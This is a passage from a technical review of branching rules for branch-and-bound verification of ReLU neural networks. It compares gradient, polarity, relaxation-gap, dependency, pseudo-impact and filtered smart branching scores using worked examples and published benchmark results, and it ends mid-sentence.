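*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a verifier that splits the unstable neurons with the largest output gradient first. This gradient is the rate at which f changes with the neuron's pre-activation. The idea comes from the same group's earlier verifier, ReluVal, which splits the input region instead of ReLUs.

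The verifier can only compute a range for the gradient, because the gradient depends on the phases of the ReLUs and many of these are undecided. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how Neurify bounds the slope of each ReLU during the forward pass. The slope is 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is unstable. A backward pass then combines these ranges with the weights to get lower and upper bounds on the gradient for every neuron. This takes about twice as much work as an ordinary gradient, because each step carries two numbers.

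In the two-neuron example, A (l = −2, u = 2) and B (l = −1, u = 3) both have an output coefficient of −1 and an undecided slope, so both gradients range from −1 to 0 and the scores tie. Multiplying by the width u − l, to account for how far each pre-activation can move, doesn't break the tie because both widths are 4. A verifier using this score would need another way to choose between the three-node tree and the five-node tree.

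The gradient measures how much an error at a neuron would matter, but not how large the error is. Wang and colleagues derive the largest possible error of an unstable neuron's relaxation, −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. They use it to show that their relaxation is tighter than ReluVal's but leave it out of the ranking, which would otherwise have selected A.

Their experiments show that splitting ReLUs helps. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, they ran 100 images at each of eight values of ε. The relaxation alone left 384 of the 800 cases undecided, and adding ReLU splits reduced this to 233. Timeouts fell most at ε = 5, from 58 to 12, and at ε = 25, from 100 to 45. On three smaller networks, splitting ReLUs settled up to 65% more cases than splitting the input region. But neither comparison includes a second way of choosing the ReLU, so the gradient may have contributed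 little. Neurify's many timeouts in Lu and Kumar's test also reflect the whole verifier, so they don't isolate the effect of the gradient either.

### Polarity

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, proposed a score that ignores the output altogether. They define the polarity of an unstable neuron as

p = (u + l)/(u − l).

Polarity lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the pre-activation's range is centered on zero. The Marabou verifier splits the neuron whose polarity is closest to zero. Given neuron A with polarity 0 and neuron B with polarity 0.5, for example, it splits A. The rule requires only the stored values of l and u, with no backward pass.

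The rule is meant to produce balanced splits. If p is close to 1, almost the whole range is positive, so the active child is nearly as wide as its parent and probably nearly as hard to solve. Balance matters to Wu and colleagues because Marabou runs subproblems on several processors at once. They compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160 seconds. With two processors, the first split takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160. Both take 310 seconds on a single processor, so this part of the argument applies only when subproblems run in parallel.

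Marabou also restricts the choice to the first k% of the unstable neurons, counting from the input, because an early neuron can affect the bounds of more neurons after it. The experiments used k = 5, so a neuron's position can matter more than its polarity.

A neuron with a lopsided input interval can still be useful, because if the verifier quickly rules out the easier phase, it can fix the neuron in the other phase without splitting. Marabou has an optional preprocessing step that tries this on every unstable neuron for up to two seconds each. Adding the step to a version that already used polarity raised the number of solved problems from 559 to 562 out of 680.

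The 680 problems came from networks for aircraft collision avoidance, aircraft taxiing and digit recognition. With eight processor cores and an hour per problem, splitting ReLUs by polarity solved 554, and splitting the input region solved 416. Most of the difference came from the digit networks, which have 784 inputs. Splitting by polarity solved 203 of those problems, and splitting the input region solved 97. On the collision avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, splitting the input region solved slightly more problems, 175 compared with 170. Wu and colleagues didn't compare polarity with another ReLU ranking, so their evidence has the same limitation as Neurify's.

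The definition of polarity above is safer to implement than the one printed by Davis and colleagues, which looks like a misprint. They use a polarity-style score, max(u/l, l/u), to shortlist neurons in Marabou, and select the highest values. Both ratios are negative for an unstable neuron, and the score is −1 for A and −1/3 for B. The printed rule therefore selects B, and in general it ranks the most lopsided neurons highest, but they describe the score as a way to find the neurons whose phase is most undecided. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would give the intended order.

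*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) applies polarity to networks whose activation function is the sign of its input. Its rule picks the neuron with the smallest polarity, which makes sense only if "smallest" refers to the absolute value.

Polarity is closely related to the height of the triangle. A little algebra gives

−ul/(u − l) = (u − l)(1 − p²)/4.

The largest gap between the relaxation and the ReLU therefore depends on both the width and the balance of the range, but polarity measures only the balance. A neuron that ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 has a perfect polarity of zero, even though its relaxation is never off by more than 0.005.

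### Worst-case relaxation error

A more principled approach chooses the split that most reduces the relaxation's total error. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) study this for networks with one hidden layer in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*. They later presented the method as a branching rule in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2025).

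The error in question is the difference between the true minimum of f and the relaxed one. The two minima may occur at different inputs. Let d be a limit on how much a neuron's pre-activation can differ between those inputs. Translated into this report's signs, their first result says that a neuron with a negative output coefficient a contributes at most

|a| · u/(u − l) · (min(d, u) − l)

to the error, and one with a positive coefficient contributes at most a · min(d, u).

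In the example, both minima occur at (1, −1), so d can be zero. The limits are then 1 for A and 0.75 for B, or 1.75 in total, compared with an actual error of 1.0.

A verifier doesn't know the true minimum, so it can't know how far apart the two inputs are. Anderson and colleagues therefore calculate d from the neuron's weights and the diameter of the input region, the largest distance between any two inputs in it. They then look for the split that minimizes the error limit in the worse of the two children. Their theorem says that the best choice is the neuron with the largest value of

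max(−a, 0) · (−l)/(u − l) · (u − min(d, u)).

The theorem is correct, but this formula gives no ranking when l and u are exact, as the paper assumes. Some input in the region then gives the neuron a pre-activation of l, and another gives u, so d must be at least u − l. For an unstable neuron, u − l is greater than u, so the last factor is zero and every unstable neuron ties. In the example, d is 4 for both neurons, and the error limit is 5 before the split and after either split.

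The rule that Anderson and colleagues actually use in their experiments drops the term with d, on the grounds that the diameter is usually small:

max(−a, 0) · (−ul)/(u − l).

They report that this simplification didn't harm performance. A better justification is that when the true and relaxed minima occur at the same input, the score is the largest error that the neuron can cause. The score is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so it selects A. For a network with one hidden layer, it is also identical to De Palma and colleagues' backup score, which did almost as well alone as the full BaBSR rule in Shi and colleagues' test.

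Anderson and colleagues justify minimizing a worst-case bound on the relaxation error by proving that minimizing the actual error is NP-hard. The proof concerns choosing a set of first-layer neurons to split together, and it reduces a known hard problem, picking K sets with the smallest possible union, to that choice. It doesn't rule out finding the best single split, which strong branching can do with a lot of computation.

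The extension to deeper networks is a heuristic without a proof. The formula needs an output coefficient for each neuron, but in a deep network the hidden layers connect to f only through other layers. Anderson and colleagues therefore invent substitute coefficients for each layer. They run the unperturbed input through the network, find the layer's two neurons with the largest outputs, and treat the layer as a classifier deciding between them. The runner-up gets a coefficient that counts as harmful, and every other neuron in the layer scores zero.

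This leaves at most one candidate per layer. The runner-up also has a large output at the original input, so it may well be active throughout the region and need no split. The backward pass already computes a real output coefficient for every neuron, and using that seems better than using the substitute.

In branch-and-bound experiments, the rule beat the leading method for splitting individual neurons on small and medium-sized networks with one hidden layer, and did about as well on large deep networks. The one-layer result fits the theory behind the simplified score, but the rule's performance on deep networks is harder to explain because the heuristic distinguishes between so few neurons.

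### The gap at a spurious counterexample

The gap of a triangle relaxation may be largest at a pre-activation unrelated to why the proof failed. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) measures the gap at the input where the failure happened. It calls its method DRG-BaB, after the directional relaxation gap.

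If the linear lower bound on f has a negative minimum, the point x* where that minimum occurs may be a counterexample. At x*, each input takes its lowest value if its weight in the linear bound is positive or zero, and its highest value if the weight is negative. The verifier runs the real network at x*. If f is positive there, x* is a spurious counterexample, which violates the property only in the relaxation.

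Running the network also gives the real pre-activation z* of every neuron. The directional relaxation gap is

δ = u(z* − l)/(u − l) − ReLU(z*) if a is negative, and δ = 0 otherwise.

The branching score is |a| · δ. Computing it takes only coefficients the verifier already has and one forward pass that it needs anyway to check whether x* is a real counterexample.

At the root of the example, x* is (1, −1), where A's relaxation is off by 1 and B's is exact, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. The rule selects A by a wider margin than any of the other scores do.

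BaBSR measures a similar gap at z = b, so its choice depends on the origin of the inputs. The new score avoids this because x* moves with the inputs.

These gaps also explain the failure precisely. Each time the backward pass replaces a ReLU with a line, the bound loses |a| times the distance between the ReLU and the line at z*. Every other step is exact, so at the root the losses of all unstable neurons add up to f(x*) minus the lower bound, provided that we also count the gaps on the lower line for neurons with positive coefficients. In the example, all of the difference comes from A.

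In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's loss also limits how much its split can raise the minimum in the child that still contains x*. If the lines for the other neurons stay the same, the bound at x* rises by exactly that loss, so the child's minimum can't rise by more. A's score of 1 is therefore an upper limit on its smaller gain, which was 0.5, and B's score of 0 matches the zero gain in one of its children.

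Li and colleagues leave out the neurons with positive coefficients because their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can already reduce the error from the lower line by adjusting its slope. The upper line is fixed by l and u, so only a split can remove its error. They tested this choice against a symmetric version that counts both kinds of gap. On CIFAR-10 problems that both versions solved, leaving out the lower gaps cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on the Base network, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide, and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The symmetric version needed fewer branches on only one problem. This advantage may not carry over to a verifier with fixed lower lines.

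The comparison with other branching rules is more mixed. The next table gives the mean number of branches and mean time per problem. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes child bounds for a shortlist of neurons.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
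| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

Compared with BaBSR, DRG-BaB reduced the mean tree size by more than 99% on Deep and 23% on Base, and reduced the time by 28% on both. On Wide, its mean tree was 58% larger and it took 23% longer. Tree size and time were also slightly worse on MNIST.

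The means depend heavily on a few hard problems. On Deep, BaBSR needed a median of one branch, so a small number of very large trees must account for its mean of 1,699. This also explains why a huge reduction in branches saved less than three seconds on average. On Wide, DRG-BaB had the lower median, 4 branches to BaBSR's 5, and was at least as fast on 93% of the problems, but its mean was worse because it did very badly on a few. DRG-BaB will therefore often be slightly faster than BaBSR but may build much larger trees on some networks.

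Unlike most work on local scores, Li and colleagues changed one part of the score at a time. Measuring the gap at the center of the input region instead of at x* raised the mean number of branches only from 8 to 11 on Deep, but from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide. Using the intercept of the upper line, which is the largest gap, makes the score close to the simplified one of Anderson and colleagues, and gave means of 11,385 branches on Deep and 96,097 on Wide. Where the gap is measured therefore seems to matter, although the medians barely changed, and on Wide the intercept had a slightly better median than the full method.

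The worst variant replaced the output coefficient with the gradient of the real network at x*. The mean rose to 310,939 branches on Deep and 695,209 on Wide. The likely reason is that any neuron that is inactive at x* gets a score of zero, however loose its relaxation is there. In the example, A would also get a score of zero at (1, −1), despite causing the whole error, because its pre-activation is exactly zero and most software sets the derivative of the ReLU to zero at that point. Neurify's gradient ranges don't have this problem because they allow for both phases, so the result isn't direct evidence against Neurify.

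### When a local score misleads

The table below gives the scores for A, B and four more neurons, all with negative coefficients. C and D are based on a pair that Li and colleagues use to show how a wide neuron can mislead a verifier. E and F are extreme cases.

| Neuron | l and u | a | z* | Size of a × width | Polarity | Size of a × largest gap | Size of a × gap at z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
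| A | −2, 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1, 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | −2, 18 | −1 | 8 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| D | −4, 4 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | −10, 10 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| F | −0.1, 10 | −3 | 0 | 30.3 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neuron F's relaxation is already tight, because l is so close to zero that the triangle is at most about 0.1 high. Splitting F therefore can't improve the bound much. A gradient score would still split F first, because F has the largest coefficient and the highest product of coefficient and width.

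E, by contrast, has the tallest triangle in the table, with a height of 5, but it affects f so weakly that the error hardly matters. It still ties with A and D for first on polarity because its range is perfectly balanced.

Multiplying the coefficient by the largest gap handles both cases. It also ranks D above C, although C is more than twice as wide. Its remaining mistake is giving B a score of 0.75 for an error that doesn't occur at x*.

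The gap at z* corrects this mistake, but it depends on a single input, and that input can be a poor guide. Consider again the pair of identical neurons from the previous section,

f = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The best slope for the lower line of the first neuron is 0.5. The linear bound is then −0.3 everywhere, so every x is a minimum. The rule for finding x* picks x = −1, because the weight of x is zero. At that point, the upper line of the second neuron touches the ReLU, so its gap is zero. The first neuron has a gap of 0.5, but its coefficient is positive and the score ignores it. Both neurons score zero, although splitting either one and recomputing the bounds would finish the proof.

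A linear program over the triangles would have found x = 0 as the only minimum, where the second neuron has a gap of 0.5. Li and colleagues considered finding x* with linear programs but rejected this as too slow for a verifier that processes thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Their faster method works well when the linear bound has a clear minimum. But when optimizing the slopes makes the bound nearly flat, tiny differences in the weights can move x* to the opposite side of the region and change which neuron the relaxation error is attributed to.

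## Scores that count the effect on other neurons

Every local score in the previous section treats a split as changing only the neuron being split. BaBSR, for example, holds the bounds of all other neurons fixed while it estimates the gain. But splitting an early neuron can tighten the bounds of many later ones and sometimes determine their phases. DeepSplit, dependency-based branching and pseudo-impact try to account for these effects.

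### A neuron that settles two others

A small network with two hidden layers shows what a local score can miss. Let x1 lie between −1 and 1, and let x2 and x3 lie between 0 and 3. The first layer contains the neuron P = ReLU(x1), and the second contains

Q = ReLU(P − x2) and R = ReLU(P − x3).

A few neurons that are always active carry the inputs forward, and the output is

f = 6.5 + 4x1 − 4Q − 4R.

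The true minimum of f is 2.5, so the property holds. Before the ReLU, P ranges from l = −1 to u = 1, and Q and R range from −3 to 1, so all three are unstable. The upper line of Q's triangle gives 4Q ≤ P − x2 + 3, and R's is similar. Combining these with P ≤ 0.5x1 + 0.5 gives a root bound of −3.5.

If P is inactive, its output is zero. The pre-activations of Q and R are then −x2 and −x3, which are never positive, so both neurons are inactive too and don't need to be split.

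| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on f | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Root | −0.5 + 3x1 + x2 + x3 | −3.5 |
| P inactive | 6.5 + 4x1 | 2.5 |
| P active | 0.5 + 2x1 + x2 + x3 | 0.5 |
| Q inactive | 3 + 3.5x1 + x3 | −0.5 |
| Q active | 1 + 1.5x1 + 4x2 + x3 | −0.5 |

Splitting P finishes the proof with three nodes. Splitting Q or R instead leaves two open children, and each needs another split, so the tree has seven nodes.

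BaBSR chooses Q or R. Each has an output coefficient of −4 and an estimated gain of 3 in both children, which matches the real gain. P has a coefficient of −2 and an estimated gain of 1 in both children, but its real gains are 6 and 4. Multiplying the coefficient by the largest gap gives the same scores, 3 for Q and R and 1 for P. Using the gap at the spurious counterexample (−1, 0, 0) is even worse, because P's relaxation is exact there and P scores zero. Polarity picks P, but only because P's range happens to be balanced.

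P's advantage depends on the verifier recomputing the limits of Q and R after the split. If it keeps the limits from the root, as De Palma and colleagues' verifier does, the inactive child of P stays at −3.5. Starting with P then takes nine nodes, and Q is the better choice.

### How DeepSplit estimates the indirect effect

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, separate three effects of a split. The direct effect is that the neuron's own relaxation error disappears from the bound on f. The indirect effect is that later neurons get narrower limits and therefore tighter relaxations. The propagation effect is that the neuron's weights pass through the true ReLU instead of a relaxed line, which is the change in the linear part that BaBSR also ignores. DeepSplit scores only the first two, because Henriksen and Lomuscio's tests suggested that the third matters little in ReLU networks.

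The estimate uses a forward pass through the network. At each unstable neuron, the pass records an error equal to the largest gap between the two lines of the relaxation. It then multiplies this error by the weights and slopes of the later layers to calculate how much the error contributes to each later neuron's upper or lower bound.

The direct score is the part of the neuron's error that reaches the output and lowers the bound on f. When the two lines are parallel, it equals the backup score that De Palma and colleagues use with BaBSR.

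For the indirect score, the calculation starts in the last hidden layer, where neurons have only a direct score, and works back toward the input. Suppose that an earlier neuron i contributes an error e to the upper limit u of a later neuron j. If u fell to zero, j would be inactive and its relaxation error would vanish. DeepSplit assumes that removing e takes j the fraction e/u of the way there. If e is negative, it widens the lower limit instead, and the fraction is e/l. Calling this fraction α(i, j), the full score is

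score(i) = direct(i) + Σ α(i, j) · score(j),

where the sum runs over the neurons in all later hidden layers. Since score(j) includes j's own indirect effect, the estimate also covers chains of effects through several layers.

In the example, Q and R are in the last hidden layer and score 3 each. P's error of 0.5 reaches each of them with a weight of 1. Q and R both have an upper limit of 1, so each fraction is 0.5. P scores 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, so DeepSplit correctly chooses P.

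The fraction is a rough guess. P's split removes all of Q's error in one child and none in the other, so 0.5 is right only as an average. Even when an upper limit falls by half, the triangle doesn't shrink in proportion. Lowering Q's limit from 1 to 0.5 reduces the largest gap from 0.75 to 0.43, a drop of 43%. The fraction can also exceed 1 when a single error is larger than the limit it contributes to. An implementer could cap it at 1, because a split can't remove more than all of another neuron's error.

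Choosing which neuron to split takes one multiplication for each pair of unstable neurons in different layers, or at most about 850,000 for a subproblem with 1,300 unstable neurons, and requires no trial bounds. But it does require the errors. To get them, a verifier that computes its bounds only by backward passes would need an additional forward pass that carries a separate number for every unstable neuron, which takes much more work and memory than BaBSR.

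The same formula can also score input splits. Halving an input's range has no direct effect, but it narrows the limits of later neurons, so DeepSplit can compare input splits with ReLU splits on one scale. It allows input splits only down to a set depth, because otherwise the search might never end.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the verifier on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 neural network verification competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. On the fully connected networks, it was 90 times as fast as VeriNet and 157 times as fast as nnenum, the two strongest competitors. On the convolutional networks, it was 7.4 times as fast as nnenum and 12.3 times as fast as VeriNet. Each figure compares the total time two tools took on their own fastest problems, counting as many problems for each tool as both could solve.

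The number of problems solved differed much less. DeepSplit proved 109 true properties on the fully connected networks, and nnenum proved 107. On the convolutional networks, the complete version of ERAN proved 251 true properties and DeepSplit proved 240, but ERAN found only 3 counterexamples, while DeepSplit found 42.

The verifier also had a new way to combine two bounding methods and a tighter encoding of the split constraints, so these results don't isolate the effect of the score. In an experiment that did isolate it, on the MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, adding the indirect score to the direct score reduced the number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643 and the time from 430 seconds to 32. The verifier solved the same 75 problems with and without the indirect score.

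This is strong evidence because only the score changed, but it comes from a single small network and a verifier that recomputes all later bounds after every split, which is the setting where an indirect effect can help. The bounding method mattered even more than the score. Without the second method, the number of branches rose to about 1.5 million.

### Splitting the neuron with the most dependants

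A dependency is a stricter relationship than the one DeepSplit's fractions measure. One neuron depends on another if fixing the phase of the second forces the phase of the first for every input in the region. In the example, Q and R depend on P because they are inactive whenever P is.

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in a verifier called Venus, which passes the problem to the integer programming solver Gurobi. Each dependency rules out a quarter of the possible combinations of phases. Venus adds the dependencies to the integer program as constraints while Gurobi runs, but Gurobi chooses the splits.

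Finding a dependency between neighboring layers takes one subtraction. Suppose that neuron i feeds neuron j with weight w, and that i's output is at most u_i. If i is inactive, its output is zero, so the verifier can take its contribution out of j's limits:

- If u_j − w·u_i ≤ 0, then j must be inactive.
- If l_j − w·u_i ≥ 0, then j must be active.

For P and Q, the first test gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the dependency holds. The test gives no dependency when i is active, because i's output can still be anywhere from zero to u_i, which leaves j's limits the same. Chains of these dependencies connect neurons several layers apart.

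Two neurons in the same layer need a different test. The verifier computes the range of each pre-activation when the other is exactly zero. If both ranges are entirely negative, for instance, then whenever one neuron is active, the other must be inactive. The other three combinations of signs give the other three kinds of dependency. The test misses identical neurons, such as the pair that misled BaBSR earlier, because it requires the ranges to exclude zero, and when one copy's pre-activation is zero, the other's is too.

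*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) turns these relationships into a branching rule for Venus2, a new version of the verifier. Venus2 builds a graph with two points for every unstable neuron, one per phase, and draws an arrow wherever one phase forces another. A neuron's score is the number of points reachable from its active phase plus the number reachable from its inactive phase. Venus2 splits the neuron with the highest score and fixes all of its dependants in each child. If the arrows from one phase lead to both phases of some neuron, the child with that starting phase is impossible and Venus2 discards it.

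In the example, P forces two neurons. Q can force at most one, because an active Q implies an active P, so the rule selects P.

The rule is meant to make the remaining integer programs easier, because fixing a neuron's phase removes one binary variable. Venus2 first tries Gurobi on the whole problem and starts splitting only if Gurobi explores more than a set number of nodes. It then makes only a few splits, to a depth of 4 or 7 in the experiments, and gives the resulting subproblems to Gurobi, which can solve them in parallel.

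Choosing a split can be slow. The stated worst-case time is proportional to L·S³·(L + S) for L layers of S neurons, or about 26 billion steps for six layers of 256 neurons. Venus2 saves time by making several splits from the same graph. It recomputes the limits and builds a new graph only when no remaining neuron has dependants.

Venus2 was tested on 336 collision avoidance and MNIST problems from the 2020 competition and solved them all, with a mean time of 97 seconds. The next best tool, nnenum, solved 293 with a mean of 237 seconds. On the collision avoidance problems alone, both tools solved everything, but nnenum was faster, taking 1.8 seconds compared with 11.3 for Venus2.

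The comparison with random splits is more informative about the branching rule. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 25 and the mean time on the MNIST networks, for the larger of the two allowed perturbations.

| Verifier | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Venus | 25, 5.5 s | 3, 1,603 s | 3, 1,595 s |
| Venus2, random splits | 25, 4.3 s | 23, 712 s | 18, 1,105 s |
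| Venus2, new graph for every split | 25, 6.6 s | 24, 472 s | 17, 1,097 s |
| Venus2, graph reused | 25, 2.8 s | 25, 383 s | 25, 606 s |

Random splits accounted for most of the improvement over the original Venus, raising the number of problems solved from 3 to 23 and from 3 to 18. Counting dependants helped further, mainly on the deepest network. But when the verifier built a new graph for every split, it solved one problem fewer on that network than with random splits, because the time spent choosing neurons cancelled the benefit of better choices.

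The more recent *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) finds dependencies by fixing each unstable neuron in each phase, running a fast bounding pass and recording which other neurons become stable. This can reveal dependencies that start from an active phase in an earlier layer, which the subtraction test can't. The method uses the resulting graph to discard impossible subproblems and strengthen constraints learned during the search, but not to choose splits. A verifier that already builds such a graph could count dependants with little extra computation, but building the graph takes two passes per unstable neuron.

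### Learning a neuron's effect during the search

Pseudo-impact estimates a neuron's importance from changes the verifier has already recorded. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for the Marabou verifier, which looks for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists.

A solution of the relaxed problem may violate some ReLUs. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output y, Wu and colleagues measure the violation as the smaller of y − z and y. The first term is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Within the triangle relaxation, the violation is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y = ReLU(z). Adding the violations of all neurons gives the sum of infeasibilities. If the verifier can reduce this sum to zero, it has found a real counterexample.

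Minimizing this sum directly is hard because of the choice between two terms at every neuron. Once the verifier picks one term for each, the sum is linear and a linear program can minimize it. Marabou therefore searches over the choices at random:

1. It switches the term of one randomly chosen neuron.
2. It solves the linear program again and compares the new minimum with the old one.
3. It keeps the switch if the minimum fell. If the minimum rose, it keeps the switch only with some probability, which is smaller for larger increases.

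The search ends when the minimum reaches zero or when the verifier has rejected a set number of switches, two in the main experiments. In the second case, Marabou has to split a ReLU.

Each switch shows how much one neuron affects the sum. If Δ is the size of the change, up or down, Marabou updates the neuron's pseudo-impact by

new value = γ · old value + (1 − γ) · Δ,

with γ = 0.5. All values start at zero. A neuron whose first two switches change the sum by 0.8 and 0.2 has a pseudo-impact of 0.4 and then 0.3. Recent changes count most because they are more likely to reflect the current subproblem. When Marabou has to branch, it splits the neuron with the highest value.

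The name "pseudo-impact" refers to pseudo-costs in integer programming. A solver that uses pseudo-costs records how much the bound rose each time it split on a variable, and uses the average to predict the gain from splitting on that variable again. Pseudo-impact also replaces a calculation with a record of past changes, but its data come from random switches between splits. It measures the sum of infeasibilities instead of the bound, and keeps one number per neuron instead of one for each direction.

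Choosing a split this way takes almost no extra computation, because Marabou would solve the linear programs anyway. But neurons that the random search hasn't tried still have a value of zero. Wu and colleagues therefore use a fixed branching order near the root, for example in the first three levels, and switch to pseudo-impact below that. This means pseudo-impact doesn't guide the earliest splits, where a bad choice does the most harm.

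The tests covered 990 problems from image classifiers and aircraft taxiing networks, with a one-hour limit for each. Adding the sum of infeasibilities to Marabou, without changing the branching rule, raised the number solved from 463 to 711. That older rule estimates how many limits a split would tighten. Replacing it with pseudo-impact raised the number to 730, with 11 more problems solved on the taxiing networks but 5 fewer on one of the MNIST networks. Running the older-rule and pseudo-impact versions in parallel solved 742, which suggests that the two rules do well on different problems.

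Davis and colleagues describe pseudo-impact as the best rule in Marabou, but their results don't show a clear lead over BaBSR. Each problem had a 30-minute time limit.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with BaBSR | Solved with pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 19 |
| Networks in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 82 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 130 |
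| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 405 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 298 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 240 |

BaBSR solved 1,192 problems in total and pseudo-impact solved 1,174. Pseudo-impact solved more on the wide networks with two and four layers, but far fewer on the narrow network with 20 layers.

### When fixing neurons and raising the bound conflict

As with P, splits that fix many neurons often also raise the bound. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues observe in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) that individual splits become less effective as the number of unstable neurons grows. This is a reason to prefer splits that fix several neurons at once.

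The aims conflict when the dependants hardly affect f. If the weights of Q and R in the output were 0.04 instead of 4, splitting P would still settle both in the inactive child. But their relaxations could loosen the bound by at most 0.06 in total, so the split would be better used on almost any other source of error. The count of dependants is the same in both cases, but DeepSplit's score differs because it weights each later neuron by that neuron's own effect on the bound.

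A count may also not reflect an imbalance between the two children. P fixes two neurons in one child and none in the other, but its dependency score is the same as if it fixed one in each. A balanced count can penalize imbalance too heavily. The formula that Davis and colleagues use for lookahead in Marabou would give P a score of zero, although P is the best split in the example.

Whether a score should prioritize settling other neurons or tightening the bound depends on how the verifier finishes a subproblem. Venus2 passes its subproblems to an integer programming solver, whose work can grow exponentially with the number of undecided phases, so settling neurons helps even if the bound barely changes. In a verifier that finishes subproblems with fast bounds, settling a neuron helps only as much as removing its relaxation error tightens the bound, and the verifier doesn't get even that improvement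 if it never recomputes the limits on later neurons.

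## Testing a shortlist of splits before choosing

The scores above predict the effect of a split without trying it. Strong branching tries every split, which is too slow. De Palma and colleagues proposed filtered smart branching (FSB) as a compromise. It shortlists a few neurons using a fast-to-compute score, quickly computes bounds on the child subproblems for each, and splits the neuron with the best bounds.

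Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes its name from "smart branching", an older rule for splitting the input region. Smart branching bounds both children of every possible input split with the Wong–Kolter backward pass and picks the input whose worse child has the highest bound. This is practical when a network has few inputs, but there are usually far more neurons than inputs, so BaBSR replaced the bounds with estimates. FSB computes bounds again, but only for candidates that pass an initial filter.

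### How FSB picks a neuron

1. One backward pass gives every unstable neuron two scores: a modified BaBSR score and BaBSR's backup score.
2. In each layer, FSB shortlists the neuron with the highest modified score and the neuron with the highest backup score. These may be the same neuron.
3. For every neuron on the shortlist, it computes a lower bound for each of the two children. It does this with both CROWN and the Wong–Kolter pass, and keeps the higher bound.
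4. It splits the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound.

The length of the shortlist depends on the number of layers, not their width. A network with three hidden layers has at most six candidates. Testing their 12 children takes 24 backward passes, plus one pass for the scores.

Because each layer has its own places on the shortlist, an early neuron can reach the testing stage even if every neuron in a later layer scores higher. This matters for networks like the one in the previous section, where splitting neuron P settled both Q and R but BaBSR ranked P last. FSB would always test P because P is the only unstable neuron in its layer.

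In the two-neuron network f = 3.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), the two scores rank the ReLUs differently, so we choose between them by comparing the bounds of the subproblems each split creates.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Modified score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Backup score | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fast bound, inactive child | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Fast bound, active child | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Worse child | 0.1 | −0.4 |

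The modified score puts B on the shortlist, and the backup score puts A there. FSB then correctly splits A.

### What the fast bounds leave out

CROWN and the Wong–Kolter pass can't use the constraint that a split adds. In B's inactive child, they still minimize over the whole input region, so their bound is 1.6 instead of 2.1.

The omission didn't affect the choice between A and B, but it does affect whether FSB chooses P. In that network, f = 6.5 + 4x1 − 4Q − 4R and P = ReLU(x1). When P is active, the linear lower bound on f is 0.5 + 2x1 + x2 + x3. The split ensures x1 ≥ 0, so the bound's true minimum is 0.5. A fast pass ignores this constraint, sets x1 to −1 and gets −1.5. Both children of Q have a bound of −0.5, so FSB splits Q and doesn't find the three-node proof.

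A newer bounding method, β-CROWN, removes this particular error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add a term for each split neuron, with a multiplier β that can be any number from zero up. For the active child of P, the bound becomes

f ≥ 0.5 + 2x1 + x2 + x3 − β·x1.

This is valid for every β ≥ 0 because x1 can't be negative in that child, so the new term can only lower the right-hand side. With β = 2, the x1 terms cancel and the bound is 0.5. However, finding a good β takes several rounds of optimization, so testing a shortlist this way would be slower.

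### A sign problem in the modified score

The printed formula for the modified score doesn't match its description. De Palma and colleagues say that it prioritizes splits that improve both children, which suggests using the smaller of the two estimated gains. They write it in terms of a multiplier λ, and the first step of their backward pass shows that λ is the output coefficient a with its sign reversed. Substituting λ = −a gives

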